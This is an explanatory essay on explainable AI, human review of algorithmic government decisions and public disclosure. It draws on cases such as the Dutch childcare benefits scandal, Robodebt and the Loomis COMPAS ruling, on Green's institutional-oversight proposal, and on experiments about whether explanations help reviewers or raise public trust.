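# Explainable AI and the public disclosure of human oversight

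## What explanation, oversight and disclosure mean

Explainable AI refers to methods that show which inputs or rules led an AI system to an output. Human oversight means people reviewing, correcting or stopping the system's outputs while it is in use. Public disclosure means releasing information to anyone, rather than only to the person affected, the organisation using the system or a regulator. Lawmakers increasingly require explanations and human oversight where AI helps make decisions about matters such as welfare and jobs. Some scholars and legislators also want organisations to publish their oversight procedures and the system's measured performance, so that people have grounds to accept the decisions as legitimate.

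A decision can be explained without being supervised or made public, though explanation, oversight and disclosure are easy to confuse. A Dutch case shows how they differ.

### Four questions about one application

In 2013 the Dutch tax authorities adopted a "risk classification model" to pick out childcare benefit applications that were likely to contain errors. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reconstructs how it worked. The developers compared correct past applications with incorrect ones. The model then scored each new application by adding up points for several dozen risk factors, including whether the applicant held Dutch citizenship. Low-scoring applications went through automatically. The highest-scoring ones went to a civil servant, who could label the applicant a fraudster but was not told why the score was high.

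Suppose a parent's application lands on that desk. A missing signature on the childcare contract was enough for the authorities to reclaim everything they had paid, which could easily be tens of thousands of euros. The parent asks what is wrong with the application and gets no answer. The parent, or anyone else, might want to know at least four things: why this application scored high, how the model scores applications in general, how often it flags people who have done nothing wrong, and what the civil servant actually does with the file.

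Explanations of individual scores can reveal part of a model's general rule, but not how often the model is wrong. Suppose the parent had learnt that lack of Dutch citizenship added points. That would partly explain the score, and if enough parents had compared their letters, they might have worked out part of the rule. To find out how often the model was wrong, somebody has to check its flags across the whole run of cases against what later turned out to be true.

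The British Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had such figures for a system that flags housing benefit claims. When it launched the system, it cited a pilot in which two out of three "high risk" cases were receiving the wrong amount, according to Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024). Over three years of real use, the ratio nearly reversed, and two-thirds of the flagged claims were legitimate, according to official figures reported in The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024). Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, had to use freedom of information law to get those figures. A claimant could not have learned the system's error rate from an explanation of her own flag, however complete.

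What the reviewer does is a separate matter. From 2014, Polish job centres used a scoring system that sorted unemployed people into three profiles based on 24 data points, and the profile determined what help a person could apply for. Clerks had the final say, but early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* show that they overrode the computer in just under 1 in 100 cases. The main reason was that they had no time to consider the decisions in detail, though they also feared trouble from supervisors. An override rate of 1 percent would be fine if the system were wrong 1 percent of the time and the clerks caught exactly those cases. Here it looks bad because of the clerks' reasons and because Poland's state auditors found that the system was ineffective and could lead to discrimination. An agency that publishes only its override rate or only its system's error rate therefore tells the public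 little about its safeguard.

### Readable models and explained ones

Explainable AI deals mainly with why a system produced a particular result and how the system works in general. One approach is to use an interpretable model, whose structure a person can read directly. A scorecard is an example, since anyone who has it can recompute the result by hand. The other approach is post-hoc explanation, in which a second method explains an opaque model's output afterward, for instance by building a simpler model that imitates the opaque one. A counterfactual explanation states how the inputs would have had to differ for the result to change, for example that the office would have granted the permit if the applicant had had more savings.

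A simpler model that imitates an opaque one may not work the same way. In *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, the public administration scholar Busuioc (2020) points out that it may rely on entirely different variables, and so gives only an approximation. For high-stakes decisions, Busuioc wants public bodies to prefer interpretable models from the start. Opaque models are sometimes more accurate, which is the usual objection, but Busuioc cites research on COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, in which models with two or three features did as well as the tool, which uses 137.

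The Dutch model does not fit this distinction neatly. According to Amnesty's description, it was in outline a scorecard, although a self-learning element changed it over time. The civil servant saw none of the points. Busuioc separates the technical opacity of a complicated model from the secrecy that an agency or vendor can impose on any kind of model, often by claiming a trade secret. Choosing a readable model removes only the technical obstacle, because the agency or vendor still has to disclose the model.

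### Who can use which answer

An explanation may be meant for the person affected, the official using the system, the regulator or the public, and one that suits one of them can be nearly worthless to another. *Beyond Transparency*, by the political theorist Pamuk, makes this point first about counterfactual explanations. Learning that more savings would have reversed a refusal helps an applicant, who can then save more. But it doesn't tell them whether the rule is sensible, or why the office chose this counterfactual from several true ones. Pamuk thinks such explanations also give the state more power over people's lives, because someone who badly needs a permit has little choice but to do what the explanation suggests.

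An official reviewing an applicant's file has to decide whether to believe the model's score. To do that, the official needs to know what drove the score and how reliable the model is for similar cases. Advice about what the applicant might change doesn't help with this decision.

A regulator can use material that would baffle both of them, such as the model's parameters or its error rates for different groups. Pamuk grants that such technical transparency lets experts find faults, but she worries that everyone else then depends on the experts. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania was unusually open about a tool that scores the risk of maltreatment for children referred to its child welfare service. It released much of the data and described the method. An evaluation that the county commissioned found no significant racial bias, while other researchers found racial disparities in the predictions.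 The dispute stayed among academics, and the families concerned had no forum to take it up.

Pamuk wants officials to give the public what she calls a system-level justification, in which they defend the target they set for the system, how well they trained it to hit that target, and who gains and loses as a result. Her best case is the algorithm that assigned British A-level grades in 2020, after the pandemic had cancelled the exams. It used each school's past results and the school's ranking of its own pupils, and almost 40 percent of students got lower grades than they expected. (Pamuk notes that it was not a machine learning system, but this does not affect the argument here.) A counterfactual explanation for each student would have been something like "rank higher in your class", which would have hidden the fact that good students at large state schools lost most. People instead based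 their protests on the government's account of its own choices, including its aim of keeping grades in line with past years. After the protests, the head of the exams regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant resigned.

Pamuk's demand also includes the question of why anyone should pursue this target at all, which the parent's four questions leave out. No explanation method can answer that question, and it is presumably one for ministers.

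### The person who checks the machine

Most laws rely on human oversight as a safeguard, but the term can describe arrangements that involve very little oversight. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) is the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions. Its paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines oversight as requiring at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. The paper adopts four conditions from earlier research for this oversight to be effective: the person needs a means of overriding the system, the information to evaluate its decisions, the authority to act on that evaluation, and intentions that fit the job.

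Explanation methods can help when overseers lack information, but not when they lack authority or have incentives to skip proper review. The Dutch civil servant plainly lacked information, but the Polish clerks' difficulty was partly a lack of authority, because some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran between 2016 and 2019, raised debts against welfare recipients by comparing tax records with the income they had declared. Staff had the power to check the debt notices and, according to the EDPS, understood enough to do so. But performance targets rewarded volume, and many staff passed the notices through without proper review. Better explanations of the notices would not have changed those targets.

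A well-placed reviewer may still show automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. The EDPS paper describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy dropped significantly when the suggestion was wrong, even among experienced radiologists. The French data protection authority, CNIL (2024), also describes the opposite problem, aversion bias, in which people reject the system's suggestions on principle. Either bias can make the combined result of person and machine worse than the machine's alone.

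Distrust is not always a bias. According to research that Pamuk cites, racial disparities in the Allegheny County tool's predictions shrank in practice because screening staff mistrusted its recommendations. Whether a reviewer helps seems to depend on the workplace and has to be measured there. In its checklist, the EDPS (2026) accepts that effectiveness depends on how an organisation designs and carries out oversight, and asks for proper documentation. That documentation can remain internal, whereas Ben Green's proposal for "institutional oversight" would require an agency to justify an algorithm, and the human review of it, in public before using it.

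### Acceptance and the right to decide

People usually justify public disclosure on the grounds of legitimacy, which has two senses. In *Legitimacy and Accountability in the Information-Era Administrative State*, the legal scholars Cohen, Edwards and colleagues (2026) use "descriptive legitimacy" for people's acceptance of an authority's decisions and "normative legitimacy" for the authority's right to make them. In their view, an agency has that right only if it acts in keeping with the reasons for giving it power. Authorization by statute is not enough, because a statute can permit arbitrary treatment.

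Disclosure could raise acceptance without changing anyone's right to decide. If an agency publishes a lot of technical material, people may take the openness as a sign of good faith and trust the system more. Pamuk argues that if people can't assess the material, there is no way to know whether that trust is deserved. The EDPS similarly worries that an explanation can make a biased model seem respectable simply because the explanation is coherent.

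Disclosure can also lower acceptance of an agency when its claim to decide has, if anything, grown stronger. Suppose an agency's staff, working alone, wrongly accused two in every ten claimants they investigated, and a new model reduces this to one in ten. If the agency publishes the new figure, the headlines will be about the one in ten, and acceptance may well fall. Disclosure also destroyed acceptance of the A-level grades, and most people would say that this loss was justified. A survey that finds trust rising after disclosure therefore measures acceptance, but it takes more than a survey to establish whether the trust is warranted.

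### Giving reasons and facing consequences

Scholarship on accountability tries to specify what is needed beyond transparency. Busuioc starts from a definition by the political scientist Mark Bovens, in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a court, a parliamentary committee, an ombudsman or the press. Each stage depends on the one before. Without information the forum does not know what to ask, and without an explanation it can't tell a fault from a hard case, so it has no basis for ordering a remedy. Busuioc therefore considers transparency necessary but far from sufficient.

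Busuioc adds that when a model advises and a person decides, a full explanation covers both how the model reached its output and what the person then did with it. The second part is often omitted. In a Wisconsin case, a trial judge referred to a COMPAS risk score when sentencing a man to six years in prison. The company behind COMPAS treated its method as a trade secret, and neither the judge nor the defendant saw it. The state's supreme court held that this did not breach the defendant's right to due process. A highly qualified person made the decision, but the defendant could not contest the basis of the score and the judge could not have explained it to him.

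Cohen and colleagues put the most emphasis on consequences. They use "oversight" to mean control over an agency, rather than a clerk checking a score. They reject the view that disclosure alone will produce this control by leading Congress or the public to read the information and demand change. They still want agencies to publish aggregate performance data, partly so that an agency cannot hide bad results. They also want the discovery of an error to trigger the correction of every affected case, without waiting for each person to appeal.

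Poland's experience suggests they are right to doubt that disclosure is enough. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained the scoring rules through freedom of information requests and a court case, and published them. According to AlgorithmWatch, this helped unemployed people understand the system and, in some cases, game it. The government dropped the system only after the Human Rights Commissioner challenged it in the Constitutional Court, which ruled against it in 2018 because parliament, not the government, should have decided what data it could use.

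## The proposal to publish evidence for human oversight before an algorithm is used

The Polish ruling came four years after clerks began using the scoring system, but the argument over the system could have taken place before they started. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) contends that governments put people in charge of checking algorithms without finding out whether people can do it. He wants an agency to gather evidence on whether they can, publish it and win approval before it uses the algorithm.

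### What 41 policies ask of people

Green collected 41 documents from around the world: 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about contested American tools (criminal justice risk scores and Allegheny County's child welfare tool). He sorted them by what they require of the human.

Twenty policies restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, the best known being the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Twelve of the twenty also let the person affected ask for a human to reconsider the decision. Fourteen other policies, including all ten about the American tools, require that officials remain free to depart from the algorithm's advice. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, which roughly means that the reviewer can overrule the algorithm, understands how it works and considers other information too.

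Green thinks all three approaches fail. An agency can escape a rule about "solely" automated decisions by adding an official who simply approves the results, and a right to later review helps only people who know about it and can wait for it. Discretion gives the official a larger role, but people tend to use it badly. London police officers who worked with live facial recognition believed its matches about three times as often as was warranted. American judges depart from risk scores, but often to detain people whose scores supported release, and they have treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. None of the seven documents defines "meaningful" involvement, and in the experiments Green cites, explanations did not make reviewers better at catching errors.

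He doubts that training can fully solve the problem. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to notice when it is wrong. Judging someone else's prediction can be harder than making one's own, especially if the reasons for it are unclear. He allows that better design may help, such as having officials record their own judgement before they see the algorithm's.

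The counts in the survey are weak evidence of how common each approach is, because Green found the documents by searching recent legislation, news and scholarship, and chose the American tools because they were controversial. His evidence about reviewers is also mixed. He cites a study in which Allegheny County's staff overrode many of the tool's errors. The survey does show that legislators rarely had evidence for a safeguard they relied on heavily. Only a test in a particular office could show whether the safeguard works there.

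### Cover for the system, blame for the clerk

Ineffective oversight wastes money, and Green argues that it also makes people more willing to accept faulty systems. Legislators who worry about an algorithm's errors add a reviewer and then worry less, but the errors remain. Calls for frequent overrides illustrate the problem. An agency should improve or stop using an algorithm that is so unreliable that officials often need to overrule it, or that leaves out something essential to the decision.

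Reviewers are also convenient to blame when an algorithm makes a mistake. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. The three companies behind the technology and the police chief blamed the officers. The chief said on national television that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated better, but he objects that they had not chosen the system and that the people who had chosen it escaped blame.

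In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) use the term "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for talk of human involvement that presents a system in the best light and leaves out the awkward facts. They attribute part of the problem to the phrase "human in the loop". In early robotics, the loop was an actual circuit in which sensors sent information to a controller and the controller sent commands back to the machine. A human supervisor could be part of that circuit. A decision about a benefit claim has no such circuit. Information arrives from many places and a decision goes out, so the phrase doesn't specify when the human sees the case or what the human can change.

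They advise anyone who meets the phrase to ask what effect the human has on the decisions, and whether anybody has evidence of it. A human with no evident effect is probably there for show. The paper is conceptual and does not measure how common this is. It also overstates its case by citing Green for the claim that there is no empirical evidence of improvement, since Green reports some. But this is a good question to ask an agency, and Green's proposal would require the agency to answer it.

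### A risk score that was not supposed to matter

Green's fullest example is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the case about the secret COMPAS score. Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included his COMPAS results, which put him at high risk of reoffending on all three of the tool's scales. It also included a warning against using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The trial judge nevertheless told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. He ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment tools.

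Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that he could not challenge a COMPAS score when the company kept the weights secret, that a statistic about a group was no basis for sentencing an individual, and that the tool improperly took his sex into account. The trial judge replied that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, reasoning that Loomis could at least check the 21 questions and answers about his record that came with the score, and could argue that the score was wrong. But it ruled that courts may not use the scores to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and that a score may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

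Any sentencing report with a COMPAS score must now also carry written cautions that the company has kept its method secret, that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, that some studies suggest it may rate minority offenders as high risk disproportionately often, and that it was built for corrections staff, not for sentencing. These cautions inform the judge and the defendant, but mostly about what nobody has disclosed or tested. In a separate opinion, Justice Abrahamson recalled that the justices themselves had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers. Over her dissent, they had also refused to hear from the company.

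Green finds the court's reasoning circular. The court valued risk scores because they give judges more complete information, but it approved the use of this one because it had not changed the sentence. A score is pointless if it may only accompany a sentence that the judge would have passed anyway. To improve sentencing, it has to change some sentences, which is what worried the court.

The court's rule still leaves some use for the tool. A defendant's record may support several sentences, and a score could lead the judge to choose one over another without deciding the matter alone. The justices also let judges use scores to help set the conditions of probation, such as drug testing, where a score could plainly make a difference.

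The safeguard is still weak, because an appeal court cannot observe whether a score tipped a judge's decision. It has to take the judge's word for how the score affected the sentence, and this judge gave one account at sentencing and another when Loomis challenged him. He may have been sincere both times. Research that Green cites suggests that people often fail to notice how far an algorithm has changed their reasoning. The limits are also hard to apply. The justices allow judges to use scores to help divert low-risk offenders from prison, but not to determine who goes there. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately to stress that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it, and a transcript seems very unlikely to show which of the two a judge did.

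The company that sells COMPAS, equivant, promoted the tool with a ruling in which the court expressed many doubts about it. equivant's *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* says that the court "affirms the use of COMPAS in sentencing", though it also quotes the court's condition that judges observe the limitations.

### What the agency would have to prove

Under what Green calls institutional oversight, the agency begins by writing a justification, in which it must first show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all. Green would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, because he thinks greater accuracy would not fix what is wrong with them. For other uses, the agency considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given the stakes.

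"Trustworthy" has a demanding sense here. The agency must have tested the algorithm on the task in question and found it accurate and fair, the data must be capable of measuring the outcome it predicts, and its source code, training data and development must be open to scrutiny. Whether the staff happen to trust it is irrelevant. The two considerations together give a default for who should decide:

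| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where rigorous research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides, alone or with people in a supervisory role | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where rigorous research shows a benefit |

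COMPAS, as the Wisconsin justices described it, would go in the top right-hand cell. Sentencing requires a lot of discretion, the tool's weights were secret, and nobody had validated it in Wisconsin, so judges should not have used it. If the score were open and well tested, it would move to the cell below, but the state would still have to show that judges sentence better with it than without it.

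Unusually, the proposal calls for experiments on the algorithm and its users together, because Green considers testing the algorithm alone insufficient. Members of the public could try the system first, in inexpensive online studies designed to find problems in how people work with it. Officials would then use it in a laboratory setting. The agency could adopt the algorithm only if the results suggested that decisions would improve and that staff could oversee it as expected. The agency's justification would also include a plan for monitoring staff once the system was running, for example by recording overrides and checking them for racial disparities. Writing in 2022, Green found no policy that required such joint tests before launch.

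Green criticises legislators for leaving "meaningful" undefined, but he leaves the definition of "improves" to the context, so an agency could choose a measure on which its system does well. His position is still better than the legislators', because critics can dispute and recalculate a published measure.

Timing is another difficulty, because a reviewer who is alert in a two-hour trial may not be alert after six months of mostly correct advice. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, the social psychologist Spatola (2026) reports from his own research that people come to depend on systems that give them direct answers, and then miss even obvious errors. He therefore wants agencies to test whether staff can still detect failures after long exposure. That would make the monitoring plan at least as important as the evidence published before launch.

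### Who gives permission

In the second stage, the agency publishes its justification and may not use the algorithm until the public or a democratically accountable body has approved it. Green's model for cities is the surveillance ordinance of Cambridge, Massachusetts. Crockford explained in *Cambridge City Council passes surveillance oversight ordinance in unanimous vote* (2018) that city departments, including the police, must ask the council's permission before they acquire or use a new surveillance technology. The council must also approve a policy for using each technology, and departments had to submit the tools they already owned. The ACLU of Massachusetts, a civil liberties group that worked with the city on the ordinance, adds that no department may fund such a tool without express approval.

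The City of Cambridge makes its surveillance technology documents public. Its *City Manager Submits Surveillance Technology Documents to City Council and the Public* (2019) lists a use policy and a set of impact reports for discussion at a council meeting that December. Departments then report every year, and the city's *City Manager Submits Second Annual Surveillance Reports to the City Council* (2020) announces the second set of reports.

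The council has also shown that it can refuse a technology. Under the 2018 ordinance, a department could have sought permission to use face recognition. In January 2020 the council voted 9–0 to remove that option, according to *Cambridge becomes the largest Massachusetts city to ban facial recognition* (2020). This was a general ban, much like those Green wants for some uses, rather than a rejection of a particular department's evidence.

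Cambridge is a better model for requiring approval before use than for deciding what evidence to publish. An early draft, the City of Cambridge's *Surveillance Technology Ordinance* (2018), aimed to balance privacy against safety and security, and the impact assessments set out a tool's estimated costs and benefits. A department could complete such an assessment thoroughly without finding out whether the officer who checks matches can recognise a false one.

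For state and federal agencies, Green suggests adapting the notice-and-comment procedure American agencies use to make rules. The agency announces a proposed rule, takes public comments, and explains how the final rule addresses them. Courts often review whether the agency really responded. But the agency still makes the decision, so if this counts as approval, it is much weaker than a vote of the Cambridge council. The strength of Green's proposal depends heavily on which of the two a government copies.

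### Whether approval could become another cover

An agency whose algorithm had wrongly cut people's benefits could deflect blame by pointing to the public consultation, just as the Detroit police chief pointed to his officers. A democratic process might protect the agency even better than a reviewer would. In *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement*, a report for a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, Karanicolas (2024) warns that a mere opportunity to give feedback can be a "procedural smokescreen" for decisions already taken. The Appeal, a news site, described a similar case in New York, where the police asked the New York Civil Liberties Union about their drone policy before starting the programme and, according to the union, ignored much of its answer.

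A binding council vote makes it harder to shift blame onto the clerk who reviews the system's decisions. Councillors who approve a bad system do so publicly, and voters can remove them, whereas the clerk never chose the system. A council can also block a system before it is used, while a reviewer can only correct it one case at a time. If the agency has published its evidence, critics can compare a later failure with what it promised. For example, if it claimed that reviewers would catch eight errors in ten and they catch only three, critics can point to that specific shortfall.

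These replies are weakest when the people affected are too few or too poor to sway a vote, as people who live on benefits often are. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) consider this group in *Rethinking the Loop*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington non-profit, and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, which supports advocates for benefit recipients. They point out that public comment on a new rule usually begins after the agency has finished its plans. A thirty-day comment period may then be too short to understand a system that took years to develop.

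They want recipients, or a body that recipients can join, to have formal powers. Even if recipients cannot approve or refuse a system, they should at least be able to obtain information from the agency and its contractors. They would also get fair pay for their work and help with technical documents. In practice, recipients can notice errors that officials miss. Karanicolas recounts that when Arkansas used an algorithm to make decisions about health care, patients realised that it was making errors while officials and the system's designers insisted that it was working as intended.

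Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban also propose that an agency should have to keep justifying its use of a system after approval. It would regularly publish how the system performs overall and for different groups, and those reports would be used to reconsider whether the system should stay in use. It would also post errors publicly and notify the people they might have affected. Managers would track when and why staff overrule the system, and a sudden fall in overrides would prompt an investigation. Karanicolas suggests two further ways to keep an approval from continuing after the reasons for it no longer hold. Enough successful appeals could reopen the original risk assessment, and agencies could plan from the start how they would retire the system.

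The benefits report is less sceptical about human reviewers than Green is. At one point it cites him for the claim that human oversight improves outcomes and limits bias, which is nearly the opposite of his conclusion, though a later passage describes the limits he found. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban concede that research does not yet show which forms of oversight work in benefits offices or what training staff need. They advise agencies to monitor whatever they try, whereas under Green's rule the same lack of evidence would be a reason not to start using the algorithm.

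### Whether unaided officials should face the same test

That rule seems to hold algorithms to an unfair standard. Officials working alone can be biased and inconsistent, but an agency doesn't have to prove otherwise before letting them decide. Green himself cites evidence that algorithms can predict more accurately and fairly than public servants. Suppose a benefits office handles 10,000 claims a year and its staff wrongly refuse 8 percent of them. If a new system would cut this to 6 percent, delaying it for a year of experiments would mean 200 more wrongful refusals.

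The office does not know that the figure would be 6 percent. It might be 11, and then waiting would spare 300 people. The case for waiting depends on how likely the bad result is and how hard it would be to undo. The difference between one official and one algorithm supports Green's position. A careless official harms the people in one caseload, and colleagues or appeals may reveal the mistakes, but a faulty algorithm can repeat its error in every office that uses it. Robodebt ran for about three years. Green adds that agencies already have ways to constrain officials' discretion, and that they can reject an algorithm and still make other changes.

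The experiments he proposes would also test the officials, whether or not he intends it, because showing that an algorithm improves their decisions requires measuring how well they decide alone. The proposal would be fairer if it also required the agency to publish that result and to say how it would address poor performance by the officials, even if the algorithm failed its trial.

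## Experiments on whether explanations help reviewers and whether disclosure raises trust

Green wants agencies to compare how well people decide with and without an algorithm. Researchers have often made that comparison in laboratory and online experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only experiments that reported how well people, the AI, and the two together performed. In more than 95 percent of the combinations, the person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision.

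### Better than people, worse than the machine

Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by the standard deviation, so that they could analyze tasks with different scoring together. People with AI did better than people alone, with a medium to large effect of 0.64. But they did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, with a small but statistically significant effect of 0.23.

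The loss was 0.27 for decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options, as reviewers of benefit claims do. For creation tasks, such as writing a text, there was a gain of 0.19. That gain could be due to chance, since it rests on only 34 of the 370 results, but the difference between the two kinds of task was significant.

The result also depended on whether people or the AI did the task better alone. Where people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46, and where the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. One of the pooled studies shows both patterns, with an AI that was right 73 percent of the time on each of two tasks. People identified birds with 81 percent accuracy alone and 90 percent with the AI. They spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 percent accuracy alone and 69 percent with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers.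 Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

Government offices usually resemble the hotel-review case, because an agency tends to buy an algorithm that predicts better than its staff. With figures like these, the agency could truthfully announce that the system had raised its staff's accuracy by 14 points, and a critic could truthfully reply that the staff had lowered the system's accuracy by four points. The agency's comparison is the right one if the law rules out full automation, because the alternative is unaided staff. The critic's comparison is the relevant one if the agency presents its staff as a safeguard against the system's errors.

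Vaccaro and colleagues point out, however, that a person who lowers average accuracy may still be worth including if they prevent rare but very serious errors. Results also varied greatly between experiments. There were signs that studies in which AI helped people were more likely to be published, so the figure of 0.64 is probably too high.

Neither explanations nor showing how confident the AI was made a significant difference to any of this. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers give both less attention. But an average effect near zero could also mean that explanations help in some cases and harm in others.

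### An explained mistake can be more convincing

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found roughly this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* They noticed that earlier studies in favour of explanations used AI systems that were much more accurate than the participants. In such a study, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will raise their scores. The researchers therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate.

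The researchers recruited 1,626 online workers and, after screening, had about 100 in each condition. Participants classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 questions from the American law school admission test. The AI, a language model of that period called RoBERTa, was right on 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the law school questions. Some participants worked alone, others saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and the rest also saw an explanation. For reviews, the researchers usually used a post-hoc method called LIME to highlight the words that had most influenced the model. For the law school questions, one of the researchers wrote short arguments for the answers.

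The conditions favoured careful work. Participants learned after every answer whether it was right, and those judging reviews earned a bonus if they got more than 90 percent of answers right, which they could not do by copying the AI.

On the beer reviews, people working alone scored 82 percent, and people who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89 percent. People who also saw an explanation of the answer scored 88 percent, which was not a significant change, and adding explanations made no significant difference on the other two tasks either. But on the beer reviews and the law school questions, explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. The AI made only eight mistakes on the beer reviews and seven on the law school questions, so the evidence that explanations lowered accuracy comes from few items.

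Suppose an office handles 1,000 claims with a system that gets 900 of them right. Explanations lead the staff to accept nine more of the correct results and to miss nine more of the 100 errors. Their overall accuracy is unchanged, but they are worse at catching errors, which is the job the law gave them. An agency that published only overall accuracy would hide this.

On the book reviews, by contrast, explanations improved accuracy by about 5 percent when the AI was wrong. Most people found those mistakes easy to spot. Bansal and colleagues think participants noticed them and learned to rely on the AI less. One participant reported giving up on its advice after two wrong answers. An official who checks fraud flags rarely gets such quick feedback.

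For the reviews, the researchers also tried explanations made up of phrases that one of them had picked by hand. On the beer task, 53 percent of participants found these useful, compared with 38 percent for the machine's highlights, but participants' accuracy did not improve significantly. An agency therefore learns little about a reviewer's performance by asking whether the explanations were helpful.

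### Showing the evidence instead of the answer

Papers from 2025 and 2026 look for other kinds of help. *Show me the evidence* (2026) distinguishes explanations and confidence scores, which tell people about the AI, from methods that get people to consider the evidence themselves. In the fact-checking experiments of *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), which focused on claims where the AI was unsure, some participants saw the evidence without the AI's verdict. On claims the AI judged correctly, their accuracy was 79.3 percent, compared with 71.3 percent without help. On claims it judged incorrectly, their accuracy was 64.0 percent, not significantly different from 61.5 percent without help. No other form of help in the study raised accuracy when the AI was right without lowering it when the AI was wrong.

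A benefits office could do the same by showing the official the payslips and the childcare contract before the risk score, or by not showing the score at all. The official would need more time for each file, which would remove some of the reason for buying the system.

Withholding the AI's answer does not always help. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) used 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence and was wrong 76 times. Seeing the AI's two most likely answers helped people when the AI was right but did not meaningfully help when it was wrong, and they adopted its wrong answers more often than not. Other participants, who worked on smaller parts of each question without seeing the AI's answers, avoided this problem but did only about as well as people with no help.

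These participants were not officials, but even trained professionals who are given explanations can be misled by a biased AI. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a study in which 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure. Advice from a biased AI, with explanations, lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. That drop is the combined effect of the advice and the explanations, so it doesn't show that the explanations made things worse.

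In an earlier study, *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) found that police officers followed recommendations that confirmed what they already thought, rather than trusting them all. That could lead officers to reject faulty advice, but it is little help when an officer and the system share a prejudice.

### What raises trust in a decision

Explanations have a better record of raising public trust than of helping reviewers. Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, compared access to the algorithm with an explanation of its decision. The experiment used a refused visa, where officials have little discretion, and a suspicion of welfare fraud, where they have a lot. Explanation had the stronger effect on trust, and some of that trust extended to the human decision-maker, but the effects were not consistent across the two situations.

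This finding casts doubt on publishing source code as a way to win trust, but it may not hold everywhere. When Fang and colleagues repeated the study in China in 2025, explanation again raised trust, and access mattered too. FORRT's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records the outcome as mixed.

Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested what an explanation has to contain. The 4,250 participants, representative of the German population by age, gender and education, were shown letters with official decisions on an asylum seeker's request to move, a daycare place and a university application. The decisions were made by an official for some participants and by a fully automated system for others. The letters gave no reason, an empty reason, the general criteria, or the criteria with a reason specific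 to the case. In the daycare letter, the specific reason was either that the centres the mother had chosen were full or, as a counterfactual explanation, that she could have had an offer if she had considered centres further away.

Participants rated fairness from one to seven. The table gives the increase over a letter with no reason.

| Reason in the letter | Decision by an official | Automated decision |
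|---|---|---|
| The decision followed the "applicable regulations" | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| General criteria | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Criteria and a counterfactual explanation | 0.74 | 1.10 |
| Criteria and the cause of the decision | 0.82 | 1.22 |

Specific reasons also made people rate automated decisions closer to those made by officials. The automated decisions still rated lower, but the gap shrank from almost 0.6 points without reasons to about 0.2 with a specific reason.

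The explanation in the first row tells the applicant nothing, because any lawful decision follows the applicable regulations. It still produced about a quarter of the gain from the full causal reason for automated decisions, and nearly half for officials' decisions. When an official decided the university application, it did about as well as the specific reasons.

Dutch research had similar results. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025) tested explanations in a mock version of a system the Dutch police use to advise the public. In a representative survey of 717 people, explaining the procedure, the rationale or both raised trust and made people more likely to follow the advice. A second survey, of 1,005 people, tested giving them specific instructions for getting the result they wanted. The article suggests that people may be responding to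 the government's effort to explain, whatever the explanation contains.

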